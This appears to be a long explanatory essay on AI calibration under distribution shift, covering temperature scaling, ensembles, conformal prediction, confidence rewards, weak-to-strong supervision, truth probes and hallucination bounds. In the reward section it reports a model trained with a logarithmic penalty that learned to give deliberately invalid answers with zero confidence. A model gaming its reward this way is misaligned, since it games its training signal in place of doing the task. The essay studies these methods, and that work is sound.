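Here the patient's old odds are 0.8/0.2 = 4, and the odds in the population fall from 1 to 1/9. The patient's new odds are 4 × 1/9 = 4/9, which is again a probability of 0.31.

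This correction takes one line, but it needs the new base rate. If 30% of the people in the programme were ill, the corrected score would be 0.63. Lipton and colleagues' method can estimate the rate from unlabelled X-rays, but only if the change is label shift. Suppose the classifier gives everyone a score of either 0.8 or 0.4, and the hospital notices that the share of people with 0.8 has fallen from 25% to 13%. Label shift explains this if 10% of people in the programme are ill. Covariate shift explains it just as well if fewer people have the kind of X-ray that scores 0.8, but 80% of those who do are still ill, as are 40% of everyone else. In that case, 45% of people in the programme are ill, and the scores need no correction.

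The classifier's scores are identical in the two cases, so the hospital could not tell from any number of unlabelled scores whether 0.8 should be corrected to 0.31 or left unchanged. It probably could tell from confirmed diagnoses for 20 people with that score, since about 6 of them would be ill if the correct figure were 0.31 and about 16 if it were 0.8.

### Temperature scaling

Developers usually repair calibration after training, with a set of held-back labelled examples. The most common method is *temperature scaling*. A neural network classifier computes a number z for each possible answer and then turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1. Temperature scaling divides every z by the same constant T first:

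probability of answer k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ exp(z_j / T)

If T is above 1, the probabilities become more even and the confidence falls. The answers stay in the same order, so accuracy doesn't change. The developer chooses the T that gives the best probabilities on the held-back examples.

Suppose two possible answers have z = 4 and z = 0. Without scaling, the classifier's confidence in the first answer is 98%. If answers like this are right 88% of the time on the held-back images, setting T = 2 lowers the confidence to match. But on blurred images the network might still compute 4 and 0 and be right only 60% of the time. Matching that accuracy would take a T of about 10, which the developer cannot determine from sharp images.

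Ovadia and colleagues tested this in 2019 by applying 16 types of distortion, such as blur, to standard test images at five levels of intensity. Temperature scaling gave a low expected calibration error (ECE) when the images had changed little, but the error rose significantly as the distortions got stronger. On handwritten digits rotated or moved sideways, nearly every alternative had a better Brier score than temperature scaling, though the uncorrected network did not. Most methods also gave confident answers to images from a different dataset that contained no digits.

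### Ensembles

*Ensembles* gave the best results under strong distortion. An ensemble averages the probabilities from several networks trained on the same data from different random starting points. Ovadia and colleagues used ten networks and found that five gave most of the benefit. A single network with twice as many filters was no better under medium or strong shift, so the benefit didn't come from size alone.

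A plausible explanation is that the training data make the networks agree on familiar inputs but let them differ elsewhere. If half of the networks continue the line like f and half turn back like g, their average at x = 1.8 is evenly split, as it should be. But if they all share a bias toward straight lines, their agreement on f will look like evidence for f even though it comes only from that bias.

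Artificial distortions might also be a poor guide to real ones. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025), Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues trained 420 classifiers on eight tasks with real shifts, including new mammography scanners, different staining of tissue samples, and wildlife cameras in new places. Ensembles still improved calibration, as did starting from a *foundation model*, a large network already trained on broad data. Combining the two gave the best calibration overall. Methods designed for calibration under shift were not necessarily better than simpler ones.

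For single networks, adding a few images unrelated to the task, such as photographs of textures, to the recalibration examples worked best, presumably because it gave the recalibration method some cases where high confidence is a mistake. For ensembles, however, it worsened the trade-off between calibration on familiar data and on shifted data. In general, Roschewitz and colleagues found that improving calibration under shift often made it worse on familiar data. We should expect this from a method that lowers confidence without distinguishing shifted cases from familiar ones.

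### Satellite images under cloud

*Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) reports a more severe test, comparing 16 networks for classifying satellite and aerial images. Eight had been trained on satellite or aerial images, seven on everyday photographs, and one was an untrained baseline. The researchers left each network unchanged and trained a simple classifier on its output. They then added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images, at five levels of severity.

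On clean images, the networks pretrained on satellite images and those pretrained on photographs were almost equal, with average accuracies of about 84% and an expected calibration error (ECE) below 0.04. At the third level of cloud, accuracy averaged over all 16 networks was 34%. Temperature scaling did not reduce the average ECE at that level, which went from 0.400 to 0.403 for the networks pretrained on satellite images and from 0.241 to 0.251 for those pretrained on photographs. The scaling constant had been fitted to clean images, so it did not account for cloud.

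Other remedies did a little better. Ensembles reduced the error somewhat at the third level of cloud, but for one network they increased it at the fifth. These ensembles combined simple classifiers on top of one shared network, so their members could not differ as much as separately trained networks would. Replacing the simple classifier with a Gaussian process, which averages over many possible functions, roughly halved the error under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images, from about 0.036 to 0.108.

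Discarding the least confident answers improves accuracy only if confidence still helps separate right answers from wrong ones. When Lehmann and colleagues discarded the least confident 10%, the gain in accuracy shrank towards zero as the images got worse, and for a few networks discarding slightly lowered accuracy. A network's calibration on clean images was also almost useless for predicting its calibration under cloud. The rank correlation between the two was 0.07, where 1 would mean the networks stayed in the same order.

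Surprisingly, the networks trained on satellite images were more overconfident than those trained on photographs, at every level of every distortion. Their internal representation of an image changed less when cloud covered it. The classifier that used this representation therefore received nearly the same input and gave nearly the same confidence, even though much of the useful information was gone. The evidence for this explanation is only correlational, and one network with a very stable representation was the least overconfident of all. The two groups also differed in architecture and size, and the photograph-trained networks had probably seen more blurred and recoloured images in training. But the result suggests that more data from the right domain will not by itself make confidence fall when it should.

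### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* returns a set of answers that should contain the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%, rather than attaching a probability to one answer.

Suppose a developer has 99 labelled examples that the model did not train on. For each one, they compute a score that is high when the model gave the right answer a low probability, such as 1 minus that probability. They take the 90th smallest score as a threshold. For a new question, the set includes every answer whose score is at or below the threshold.

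The guarantee assumes that the new case and the old ones are *exchangeable*, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. The right answer's score in the new case is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all the scores. It has a 90% chance of being in the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the right answer. The guarantee holds however bad the model is, although a bad model will produce large sets.

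Like calibration, the guarantee applies to the average over all cases. For example, the sets might contain the right answer in every easy case but only half of the hard ones. Coverage is then 90% if a fifth of the cases are hard, but falls to 75% if the share of hard cases rises to half.

If the change is a covariate shift, the developer can restore the guarantee by giving each old example a weight of Q(x)/P(x), as in reweighted training. The weights come from a classifier trained to distinguish old inputs from new ones, which requires a sample of new inputs but not their labels. The new case also gets a weight, and because its score is unknown, the method treats that score as infinite. If the new case is so unlike the old ones that it has more than 10% of the total weight, the threshold becomes infinite and the set contains every possible answer, so it is certain to include the right one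 but is useless.

This happens easily with prompts to a language model, and the weights are also almost impossible to estimate from raw text. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) first converts each prompt to a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and estimates the weights from those lists. It also replaces the new prompt's weight with one that depends only on the old prompts, by default the largest of their weights. On exam questions from many subjects, coverage was more reliable than with the standard method, especially when the subjects differed greatly. The developer still needs a batch of prompts from the new subject, so the method can't help with the first question from that subject.

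Conformal prediction can also fail when the data have not shifted. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) kept the questions and the trained models fixed and changed only the settings for running the models. One setting was quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. The other was temperature, the same constant T as above, which operators often adjust for other reasons.

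Eight small language models took a hard multiple-choice test with a target coverage of 90%, meaning that the set of accepted answers should include the right one 90% of the time. Average coverage was 90.2% when the settings matched those used for calibration, but 63.9% when they differed, with a worst case of 50.8%. A change in temperature can cause such a drop. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.3 and a wrong one 0.7, and the set includes any answer with a probability above 0.25. Halving the temperature squares the two probabilities and rescales them, so the right answer falls to about 0.16 and is excluded from the set.

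This is not distribution shift by the definition used here, because the questions and answers still come from the same distribution. It breaks the guarantee in the same way, though, because the old and new scores are no longer exchangeable. It is easier to fix, because an operator can test all the settings in advance but can't test all the possible changes in the world. Doula and Mühlhäuser prove that using the largest threshold from any setting keeps coverage at 90% or more for all of them, although it makes the sets larger.

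### Why base models are calibrated at all

Base models are often well calibrated, even though nobody trains them to report their confidence. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation that also predicts when calibration should fail.

They measure confidence by asking the model the same question 50 times and grouping the answers by meaning, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. The model's confidence is the share of its answers in the largest group. Calibration is how closely this share matches how often that group's answer is right.

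The argument starts from the training loss. A base model learns by reducing its average *cross-entropy loss*, which for each piece of training text is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. Suppose that on some kind of question a model gives its favourite answer a probability of 0.7, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. If there is just one other possible answer, the average loss is

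−0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 ≈ 0.696

If the model lowered its probability for the favourite to 0.6 on all such questions, its loss would fall to 0.673 without the model learning any new facts. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense if and only if no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss.

The next step is to assume that pretraining removes any such loss that is easy to remove. This is plausible because the model only needs to have no simple improvements left, not to be the best possible one. There are proofs of related but weaker statements.

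A language model writes one token at a time, so to make "Paris" less likely as its final answer to "What is the capital of France?", it has to change the probability of the first word, whether that word is "Paris", "It's" or "The". It can do this only if it can predict, before writing anything, how likely it is to answer "Paris". If it can, the adjustment is easy and takes only a small addition to the network. The model has to predict its own answer accurately, but it doesn't need to know whether that answer is correct.

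So base models should be calibrated on questions that they answer directly. They aren't necessarily calibrated when they use chain-of-thought reasoning, because a model usually can't predict the result of a long calculation before working through it. Post-training with rewards doesn't necessarily preserve calibration either, because it doesn't minimise cross-entropy loss.

Distribution shift matters in this argument because miscalibration raises the loss only on the kinds of text that the model trains on. If a type of question hardly ever appears in the pretraining data, being overconfident about it barely raises the loss, so training does little to correct it. The argument requires each set of test questions to resemble a reasonably large part of the pretraining data. Nakkiran and colleagues say that TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, does not meet this condition,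 and that they would not be surprised to find models miscalibrated on it.

### Testing the explanation

They tested these predictions in more than 650 experiments with models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions. Nearly all the base models that answered directly, in a word or a sentence, were well calibrated. Size made no significant difference to calibration, even below a billion parameters. Since small models get many more questions wrong, their answers must also vary more from one attempt to the next for them to be well calibrated.

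Instruction tuning by reinforcement learning damaged the models' calibration, usually by making them overconfident. In one comparison of three versions of the same model, the base version and a version trained to imitate example answers were both fairly well calibrated. The third version, which had also been trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, was significantly miscalibrated. This last training method does not reward accurate probabilities.

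Chain-of-thought reasoning made base models underconfident on mathematics. Their most common answer was almost always right, but it made up much less than 100% of their answers because many attempts went wrong in different ways. The same models were calibrated on the same kinds of problems when they had to answer immediately, so mathematics itself was not the cause.

The researchers tested more directly whether models could predict their own answers. They trained a small add-on to predict the distribution of a model's final answers right after the model read the question. On school mathematics problems, the easier this prediction was to learn, the better calibrated the model was. A developer could use this test to predict where calibration will fail before collecting any labeled answers.

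I find this the most informative account of calibration in base models because it made risky predictions and most of them held.

This account also explains why language models differ from image classifiers, which are sometimes badly overconfident. Developers of language models stop training before the loss on held-out text rises, while developers of classifiers care more about accuracy and often keep training after the loss has started to rise. Two steps of the account rest on partial proofs, and the tests cover only four sets of questions.

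### Rewarding accurate confidence

Much post-training gives a model a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Wrong guesses aren't penalized, so a model gets the most reward by always giving its most likely answer. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani et al., 2026) notes that such training often collapses a model's range of answers onto a single one. This collapse removes the spread of answers that made the base model calibrated.

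A method known as RLCR, from *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), asks the model to state a confidence q along with its answer and subtracts a penalty for inaccurate confidence:

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the best confidence to state is q = p, and the expected reward is then p². This increases with p, so the model also does best to choose the answer that is most likely to be right.

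Like the squared penalty, a logarithmic penalty makes q = p the best report, but it can reward giving up more than trying. For an answer with a one-in-three chance of being right, the expected reward is about 0.11 with the squared penalty and −0.30 with the logarithmic one. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero gets a reward of 0 under both. In a small test task, a model trained with the logarithmic penalty learned to give an invalid answer with zero confidence nearly every time, and its ECE and accuracy were both 0.00. A model trained with the squared penalty was right 34.4% of the time and had an ECE of 0.02.

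*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) asks a model for its confidence twice. Before reasoning, the model estimates how often it will solve the problem, and training compares this estimate with the share of its attempts that succeed. After answering, it estimates whether that answer is right. The researchers trained models on mathematics problems with numerical answers, then tested them on similar problems and on three unfamiliar sets of questions: GPQA (graduate-level science), TriviaQA (trivia) and SimpleQA (factual questions chosen to be hard). The table gives the ECE of the final confidence for a 7-billion-parameter model.

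| Training method | Similar mathematics | GPQA | TriviaQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for right answers only | 0.211 | 0.609 | 0.317 | 0.789 |
| RLCR | 0.092 | 0.149 | 0.161 | 0.546 |
| CALIBER | 0.028 | 0.093 | 0.082 | 0.296 |
| *Accuracy with CALIBER* | *78%* | *38%* | *63%* | *5%* |

Training for calibration on mathematics clearly helped on other subjects, but the benefit didn't transfer fully. CALIBER's error was about three times as large on GPQA and TriviaQA as on mathematics, and ten times as large on SimpleQA.

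The Brier scores are less encouraging. On GPQA, CALIBER scored 0.246, slightly worse than the roughly 0.236 a forecaster would have scored by stating the model's actual accuracy, 38%, for every answer. The 7-billion-parameter model's confidence on GPQA was therefore about right on average but did little to separate correct answers from incorrect ones. On TriviaQA, its score of 0.173 was much better than the 0.233 from the equivalent constant forecast, so its confidence was informative there. A 30-billion-parameter model beat the constant forecast on GPQA as well.

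### Calibration without an answer key

Training of this kind needs questions with known answers, which are often missing in a new domain. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) avoid this need in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* by asking a model each question twice and recording only whether the two answers match. A single match is weak evidence about one question, but among many questions with similar confidence scores, the share of matches shows how consistent the model is at that level. A developer can then replace each score with the share of matches at its level. After that, the model needs to answer each new question only once.

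Across 36 combinations of models and question sets, this reduced the average expected calibration error (ECE) to 0.069, compared with 0.197 for confidence based on token probabilities. A version that learned a new score from the model's internal state reached 0.083 and was better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

The researchers then calibrated on one language or task and tested on another, where their mathematical guarantee no longer applies. Averaged over these shifts, the ECE was 0.175 for token probabilities, 0.134 for recalibrated token probabilities and 0.110 for the learned score. But when the shift was between two sets of mathematics problems, recalibration raised the ECE of token probabilities from 0.101 to 0.140. The relation between token probability and agreement had evidently changed, just as the best temperature changes when images are blurred.

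Since the method needs no labels, a developer could collect new pairs of answers after a shift and calibrate again. Confidence would then match how consistent the model's answers are, but not necessarily how often they are correct. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time is perfectly consistent, so it would be assigned high confidence. An ensemble of networks that all continue the straight line has the same problem.

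### When a lower ECE is not better calibration

*When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a further problem with comparing models by ECE. If a model assigns the same confidence q to every answer and its accuracy a is below q, its ECE is q − a. Suppose two models assign 90% confidence to every answer, and one is right 85% of the time and the other 60%. Their ECEs are 0.05 and 0.30, so the more accurate model looks much better calibrated, although its confidence is no more informative.

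To remove this effect, the researchers compared pairs of models only on questions that both got right or both got wrong, or reweighted one model's answers so that the accuracies matched. They also had both models judge the same candidate answers. The model that had looked better calibrated often turned out to be worse calibrated. In some settings, this happened in 53% of the comparisons between small and large models and 65% of those between models with and without extended reasoning.

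In the CALIBER results, the three versions of the 7-billion-parameter model had nearly the same accuracy on each set of questions, so comparing them on the same set is fair. The larger model's ECE on GPQA was 0.130 with RLCR and 0.025 with CALIBER, but its accuracy was 43% with RLCR and 58% with CALIBER, so part of the gap in ECE may come from the difference in accuracy.

Comparing columns is even harder, because accuracy falls from 78% on mathematics to 5% on SimpleQA. A model that stated 80% confidence in every answer would have an ECE of 0.02 on mathematics and 0.75 on SimpleQA. CALIBER's error of 0.296 on SimpleQA means its average confidence was at most about 35%. It had become much less confident on the unfamiliar questions, but people who relied on that confidence would still have trusted it far too much.

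## Can a model be right where its training data are wrong or silent?

Better calibration would help people decide which of a model's answers to doubt, but it would not correct any of them. To go beyond its data, a model must sometimes give the right answer where the training text contains a wrong one or none.

### Averaging out errors

A model can be right even where many of its training data are wrong, provided that the errors differ. Suppose 101 people answer a yes-or-no question, each with a 60% chance of being right, and their errors are independent. About 40% of the individual answers are false, but the majority answer is right about 98% of the time, because it is wrong only if at least 51 people err. Reaching this accuracy requires no new evidence, only counting the answers and assuming that the errors are independent.

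The result depends heavily on that assumption. Suppose instead that one question in ten touches on a popular misconception. Each person has a 15% chance of being right about those questions and a 65% chance on the rest, so each is still right 60% of the time overall. The majority is then nearly always right about the ordinary questions and nearly always wrong about the misconceptions. Its accuracy is about 90%, and adding more voters would not raise it. *Odds Law* (2026) proves the general rule that, as voters are added, the majority's error rate approaches the share of cases in which something the voters share makes each of them more likely to be wrong than right.

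A base model trained on all these answers learns their proportions. If it samples answers in the same proportions, it will be right only as often as the average source. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves that such a perfect imitator cannot beat its best source when all the sources cover the same questions. But if an operator lowers the temperature to near zero, the model always gives its most probable answer, which is the most common one among the sources.

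Zhang and colleagues tested this on chess, using a collection of about a billion online games. They trained small transformers to predict the next move from the written record alone, without giving them a board or the rules. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. At a temperature of 0.001, the first two played at a rating of around 1500. On this kind of scale, a player rated 500 points above an opponent should score about 95%.

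Weak players often play sensibly until they blunder, and different players blunder differently, so the most common move in a position tends to be a decent one. Lowering the temperature raised the average estimated chance of winning by only 2.15 percentage points per move, but much of that came from large gains in a few positions. The third model did not surpass its data. Zhang and colleagues suggest that stronger players' moves were too alike, and they found less variety in the games with higher rating limits. They also wrote that removing errors in this way is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert.

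In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) later studied facts instead of chess. They invented a world of fictional people and places, simulated experts who each held many false beliefs about it, and trained the language model GPT-2 on what the experts "wrote". With 100 experts who were each right about only 20% of the facts, the model got over 80% right. The experts' errors were scattered over many different wrong answers, so the right answer could be the most common one without a majority.

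They also considered misconceptions that most non-experts share. Choosing the most common answer fails for these, unless people write mostly about what they know. For example, many people may be wrong about inheritance law, but lawyers may write most of the text about it. In the simulations, models came close to perfect accuracy even when each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, as long as there were enough experts and they wrote almost entirely about their own subjects.

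### Errors that most sources share

Lowering the temperature improved the chess models, but it makes shared errors more frequent. If most documents complete a sentence with the same mistake, a model at a temperature near zero makes that mistake every time.

Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans built TruthfulQA in 2021 to measure such errors. It has 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. The best model they tested answered 58% of them truthfully, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. That pattern did not hold for GPT-4. According to OpenAI's technical report (2023), its base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on these questions, but it improved greatly after post-training. Because post-training adds human feedback, that improvement does not show that a model can correct a popular error from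 the text that contains it. The questions and answers have also been online for years, so high scores are weak evidence about misconceptions that nobody has catalogued.

Asking several models helps less than it might, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, rather than the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even if they came from different companies. This doesn't prove that the models copied the same false text, because some wrong options are more plausible than others.

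*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, although some of those correct answers may have been lucky guesses.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured the same problem with Fermi estimates, which are rough numerical answers to questions like how many piano tuners work in Chicago. The errors of different models had a correlation of 0.591. If n estimates have errors with correlation c, together they are worth about

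n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

independent ones. Thirty estimates from different models were therefore worth only 1.65, and no number of further models with the same correlation would bring the total above 1.7. Mistakes in the answer key could also produce such a correlation, but an audit flagged only 5.5% of the questions, and removing them made little difference.

### Weak teachers and strong students

A model may also correct a single biased teacher if it has learned enough elsewhere. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, had a small language model label examples and then trained a much larger one on those labels, mistakes included. The experiment stands in for a future in which people supervise systems more capable than themselves. The measure of success is

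gap recovered = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

where the ceiling is the accuracy of the same student trained on correct labels. If the teacher gets 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap.

On language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half of the gap. It recovered nearly 80% when training also encouraged confident predictions, which makes it easier for the model to predict something other than a doubtful label. It recovered much less when the task was to predict which chatbot answers people prefer.

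Burns and colleagues argue that the student had already learned the relevant distinctions in pretraining, so the labels only had to indicate which ones to use. GPT-4 therefore went beyond its labels, but it is unclear whether it went beyond its pretraining data, which included plenty of human work on similar tasks. Burns and colleagues warn that this may make the problem artificially easy. No such work would exist for abilities that no person has.

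Later work has found limits. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves bounds on the student's error and calibration that depend on the teacher's, and warns that a student trained too long on weak labels will learn the mistakes in them. Distribution shift can reverse the benefit. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained a teacher on ordinary photographs and had it label distorted ones. For 11 of 19 kinds of distortion, the student ended up less accurate than the teacher. Using several teachers and learning during training which to rely on worked better, since some teachers performed much better under the shift than others.

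Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave the problem to a team of AI agents. A small teacher model trained a somewhat larger student to judge which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% within five days, and their best method also worked on mathematics and code.

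The result is striking, but the agents could submit predictions without limit and see a score based on the correct labels. People supervising a system on questions they cannot answer would have no such score. When the researchers tried another of the agents' methods on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy rose by 0.5 points, too little to distinguish from noise.

### Reading truth from a model's internal activity

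One of the agents' methods recovered 93% of the gap by searching the student's internal activity for a sign of which answers were true. Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, called *activations*, as it processes text. A *probe* is a small classifier that takes activations as input. To build a truth probe, researchers run a model on statements such as "Madrid is in Spain" and "Madrid is in Peru", record the activations h, and fit weights w so that the weighted sum w · h is high for true statements and low for false ones. The weights define a direction in activation space.

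If a single direction in a model's activations separated true statements from false ones on every topic, people could use it to check claims they cannot judge themselves. It might even reveal when a model repeats a popular error that is represented as false in its activations. But researchers have to find the direction by fitting a probe to statements whose truth they know, so using it on other statements is another case of distribution shift.

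Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported in 2023 that truth directions carry over between topics. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) rechecked their results against a classifier that uses only the wording of each statement. Probes trained on comparisons of numbers, some with "larger than" and some with "smaller than", were 97% accurate on statements about Spanish–English translation, compared with 49% for the wording classifier. The probes' accuracy is hard to explain unless the model represents truth in a similar way on both topics.

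Other transfers failed badly. Probes trained only on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" statements were 7% accurate for a model with 13 billion parameters and 55% accurate for one with 70 billion. Guessing would give 50%, so the smaller model's probe had nearly all the answers backwards. It had probably learned to detect whether the first number was larger, which matches truth in the first set and falsehood in the second. Training on both kinds of comparison removes that shortcut.

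Negation can cause the same reversal. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple facts were nearly perfect on those facts from the fourth layer onwards, but between the fourth and tenth layers they classified true negated statements as false and false ones as true. Probes from the middle layers handled both forms well, but a developer who tested only on the original facts could easily pick a layer where the probe gets negated statements backwards.

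The evidence on whether probes transfer across kinds of task is mixed. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found widespread failures to transfer, although probes did transfer among three sets of factual questions. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes trained on simple factual statements generally did better on exam questions than probes trained on the exam questions themselves. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) summarizes recent tests, including findings that probes transfer weakly outside their training distribution and are sensitive to paraphrases and typos. Training probes on several varied datasets together improves transfer.

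Even a perfectly general probe would detect only what the model represents as true. If nearly all the training text contains the same error, the model may well represent that error as true, and the probe would then label it true.

### Combining what different sources know

When the training data don't answer a question, there are no answers to count, but the answer may still follow from facts the data do contain. If one author writes that a novelist was born in a certain town, and another writes which country the town is in, the novelist's country of birth follows even though neither author mentioned it.

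Abreu and colleagues tested this in their fictional world by asking questions that required one fact from each of two experts. The model had learned the separate facts almost perfectly, but it answered only 34% of these questions correctly, compared with 20% for guessing based on which answers were common. When it wrote out the intermediate step, such as the name of the town, it answered over 60% correctly. The training data determined all of these answers, and the extra computation let the model reach many of them.

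### How much is missing?

Computation does not help with arbitrary facts, such as what a stranger ate for lunch last Tuesday. But we can estimate how many such facts a training set leaves out.

Suppose a training set contains a million statements, each drawn independently from the same distribution, and 200,000 of them are monofacts, statements that appear exactly once. If we remove one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that it was a monofact and so doesn't appear among the rest. The removed statement is like a fresh draw, so about 20% of fresh draws should also be new. The missing mass, which is the total probability of true statements absent from the sample, is therefore roughly the share of the sample that appears exactly once. This is called the *Good–Turing estimate*.

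*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a guarantee for the estimate. With N statements, the error is at most

1/N + 2.42 × √(ln(4/δ) / N)

with probability at least 1 − δ. For a million statements and 95% confidence, that is about half a percentage point. The guarantee holds for any distribution, but only if new statements come from the same one as the sample.

### Why a calibrated base model makes false statements

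Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, used this estimate to prove a lower limit on how often a model makes things up:

false statements ≥ monofact rate − calibration error − small terms

Calibration here compares the model's output with the language it was trained on. If we group statements that the model gives the same probability, the model is calibrated when its total probability for each group matches the share of real statements that belong to that group. Base models tend towards calibration because of how they are trained, and Nakkiran and colleagues argue this for a related kind of calibration.

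If 20% of real statements are new, a model that only repeats its training data gives them zero probability, so its calibration error is 20 percentage points. A calibrated model must give about 20% of its probability to statements it has never seen. Almost all of these will be false if false statements far outnumber true ones and the data do not help to tell them apart.

With 20% monofacts and a calibration error of 2%, the share of the model's statements that are false is at least 18% minus two small terms. For a bound that holds with 99% probability, the terms are 7/√n, where n is the number of training documents, and 300 times the ratio of true facts to possible falsehoods. With a million documents and a million possible falsehoods for every true fact, they are 0.7 and 0.03 percentage points, so at least about 17.3% of the model's statements are false.

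The proof needs several assumptions:

- Each document states at most one fact, and the documents are independent draws from one fixed distribution.
- The training data contain no false statements.
- Possible false statements vastly outnumber true ones.
- Given the training data, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true and has the same expected probability of turning up.
- The model writes freely, without a prompt.

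Some of these assumptions favor the model. Real training data contain errors, and real prompts may come from an unfamiliar distribution, and both can add falsehoods. Kalai and Vempala also stress that the limit concerns arbitrary facts. The limit gives no reason for a model to get 572 < 120,523 wrong, since a rule settles that, or to invent the title of a book that the training data mention many times. Post-training can reduce the rate of false statements below the limit by giving up some calibration.

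Giving up calibration does not help by itself, though. In *Innovation*, Das and Srivastava (2026) prove that, under much the same assumptions, a model almost certainly risks making false statements if it gives any probability to statements absent from its training data, whether or not it is calibrated. It can avoid this risk by only repeating its training data, but then it can never discover anything.

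### No room for discovery

If all unseen statements are assumed equally likely to be true, a model can make almost no discoveries. Its expected rate of discovery is the sum, over all unseen statements, of the probability that the model produces the statement times the probability that the statement is true given the data. This rate cannot exceed the highest probability of truth of any unseen statement. If there are a million falsehoods for every truth and no way to tell them apart, that highest probability is about one in a million. A model that devotes 20% of its output to unseen statements would then make one discovery in about five million attempts.

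This argument resembles the no-free-lunch theorem, in which averaging uniformly over all possible worlds makes learning impossible. Both pessimistic conclusions follow from assuming that the data give no reason to favour one unseen case over another. That assumption is reasonable for strangers' lunches but not for chemistry, where a compound that resembles known stable ones is much more likely to be stable than a random combination of elements.

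Das and Srivastava also point out that, in this framework, a "fact" is any statement the source of the training data could have produced. For a model trained on a sample of Wikipedia, anything Wikipedia would never state counts as a falsehood. A true statement that no existing source would make is therefore a hallucination by definition.

### A frontier of plausible candidates

*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine et al., 2026) keeps the assumption of equal likelihood for the vast majority of unseen statements but drops it for a small *frontier* of plausible candidates. Given the training data, each candidate on the frontier has a probability of being true between α and β. These limits exclude statements that the data already settle and statements that are very unlikely to be true.

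Let γ be the average probability of truth among the frontier statements that a model produces, counting each as often as the model produces it. Then

discoveries / falsehoods on the frontier = γ / (1 − γ)

If γ is 0.2, the ratio is 0.2/0.8, or one discovery for every four falsehoods, and if γ is 0.5, it is one to one. Safer guesses raise the ratio but tend to yield smaller advances. The formula describes a model's raw output, before any checker is used to separate true candidates from false ones.

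The monofact rate now limits discoveries as well as falsehoods. Leaving out the small terms, the expected rate of discovery is

- at most β × (monofact rate + calibration error), and
- at least α × (1 − ρ) × (monofact rate − calibration error),

where ρ is the share of the model's unseen statements that fall outside the frontier. Take the same 20% monofacts and 2% calibration error, and suppose that α is 0.1, β is 0.3 and ρ is 0.5. Discoveries then make up between 0.9% and 6.6% of the output. Uzunoglu and colleagues acknowledge that α and β are hard to estimate in practice, so the useful prediction is the direction: more monofacts should bring more discoveries.

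### Testing the prediction on materials and DNA

They tested this with two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b-it. In the materials task, a model received chemical elements, target properties and a description of a crystal's geometry that left out the identity of each atom. It had to name the exact formula. The training examples came from a November 2024 copy of the Materials Project, a public database, and the test used formulas that first appeared in the September 2025 copy. Both models' pretraining data ended before November 2024.

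A monofact here was a set of elements that occurred in only one training example. The researchers built training sets of equal size with monofact rates from 0% to 100%. Each model trained first on 10,000 examples, then on 4,000 more that included reasoning written by another model, Claude Opus 5, which had seen the answers. The table shows how often at least one of 16 attempts by gpt-oss-20b gave the right formula (pass@16).

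| Information given to the model | 0% monofacts | 50% monofacts | 100% monofacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elements, properties and geometry | 21.3% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
| Elements and properties only | 13.9% | 15.3% | 20.6% |

In the DNA task, a model received a sequence of 200 bases and the desired change in its regulatory activity in three human cell lines. It had to find the position and new bases of the single edit that produces this change. A sequence counted as a monofact if it shared no stretch of more than 150 bases with any other training example. Discovery rose steadily with the monofact rate in both tasks and for both models, whether they had one attempt or 16.

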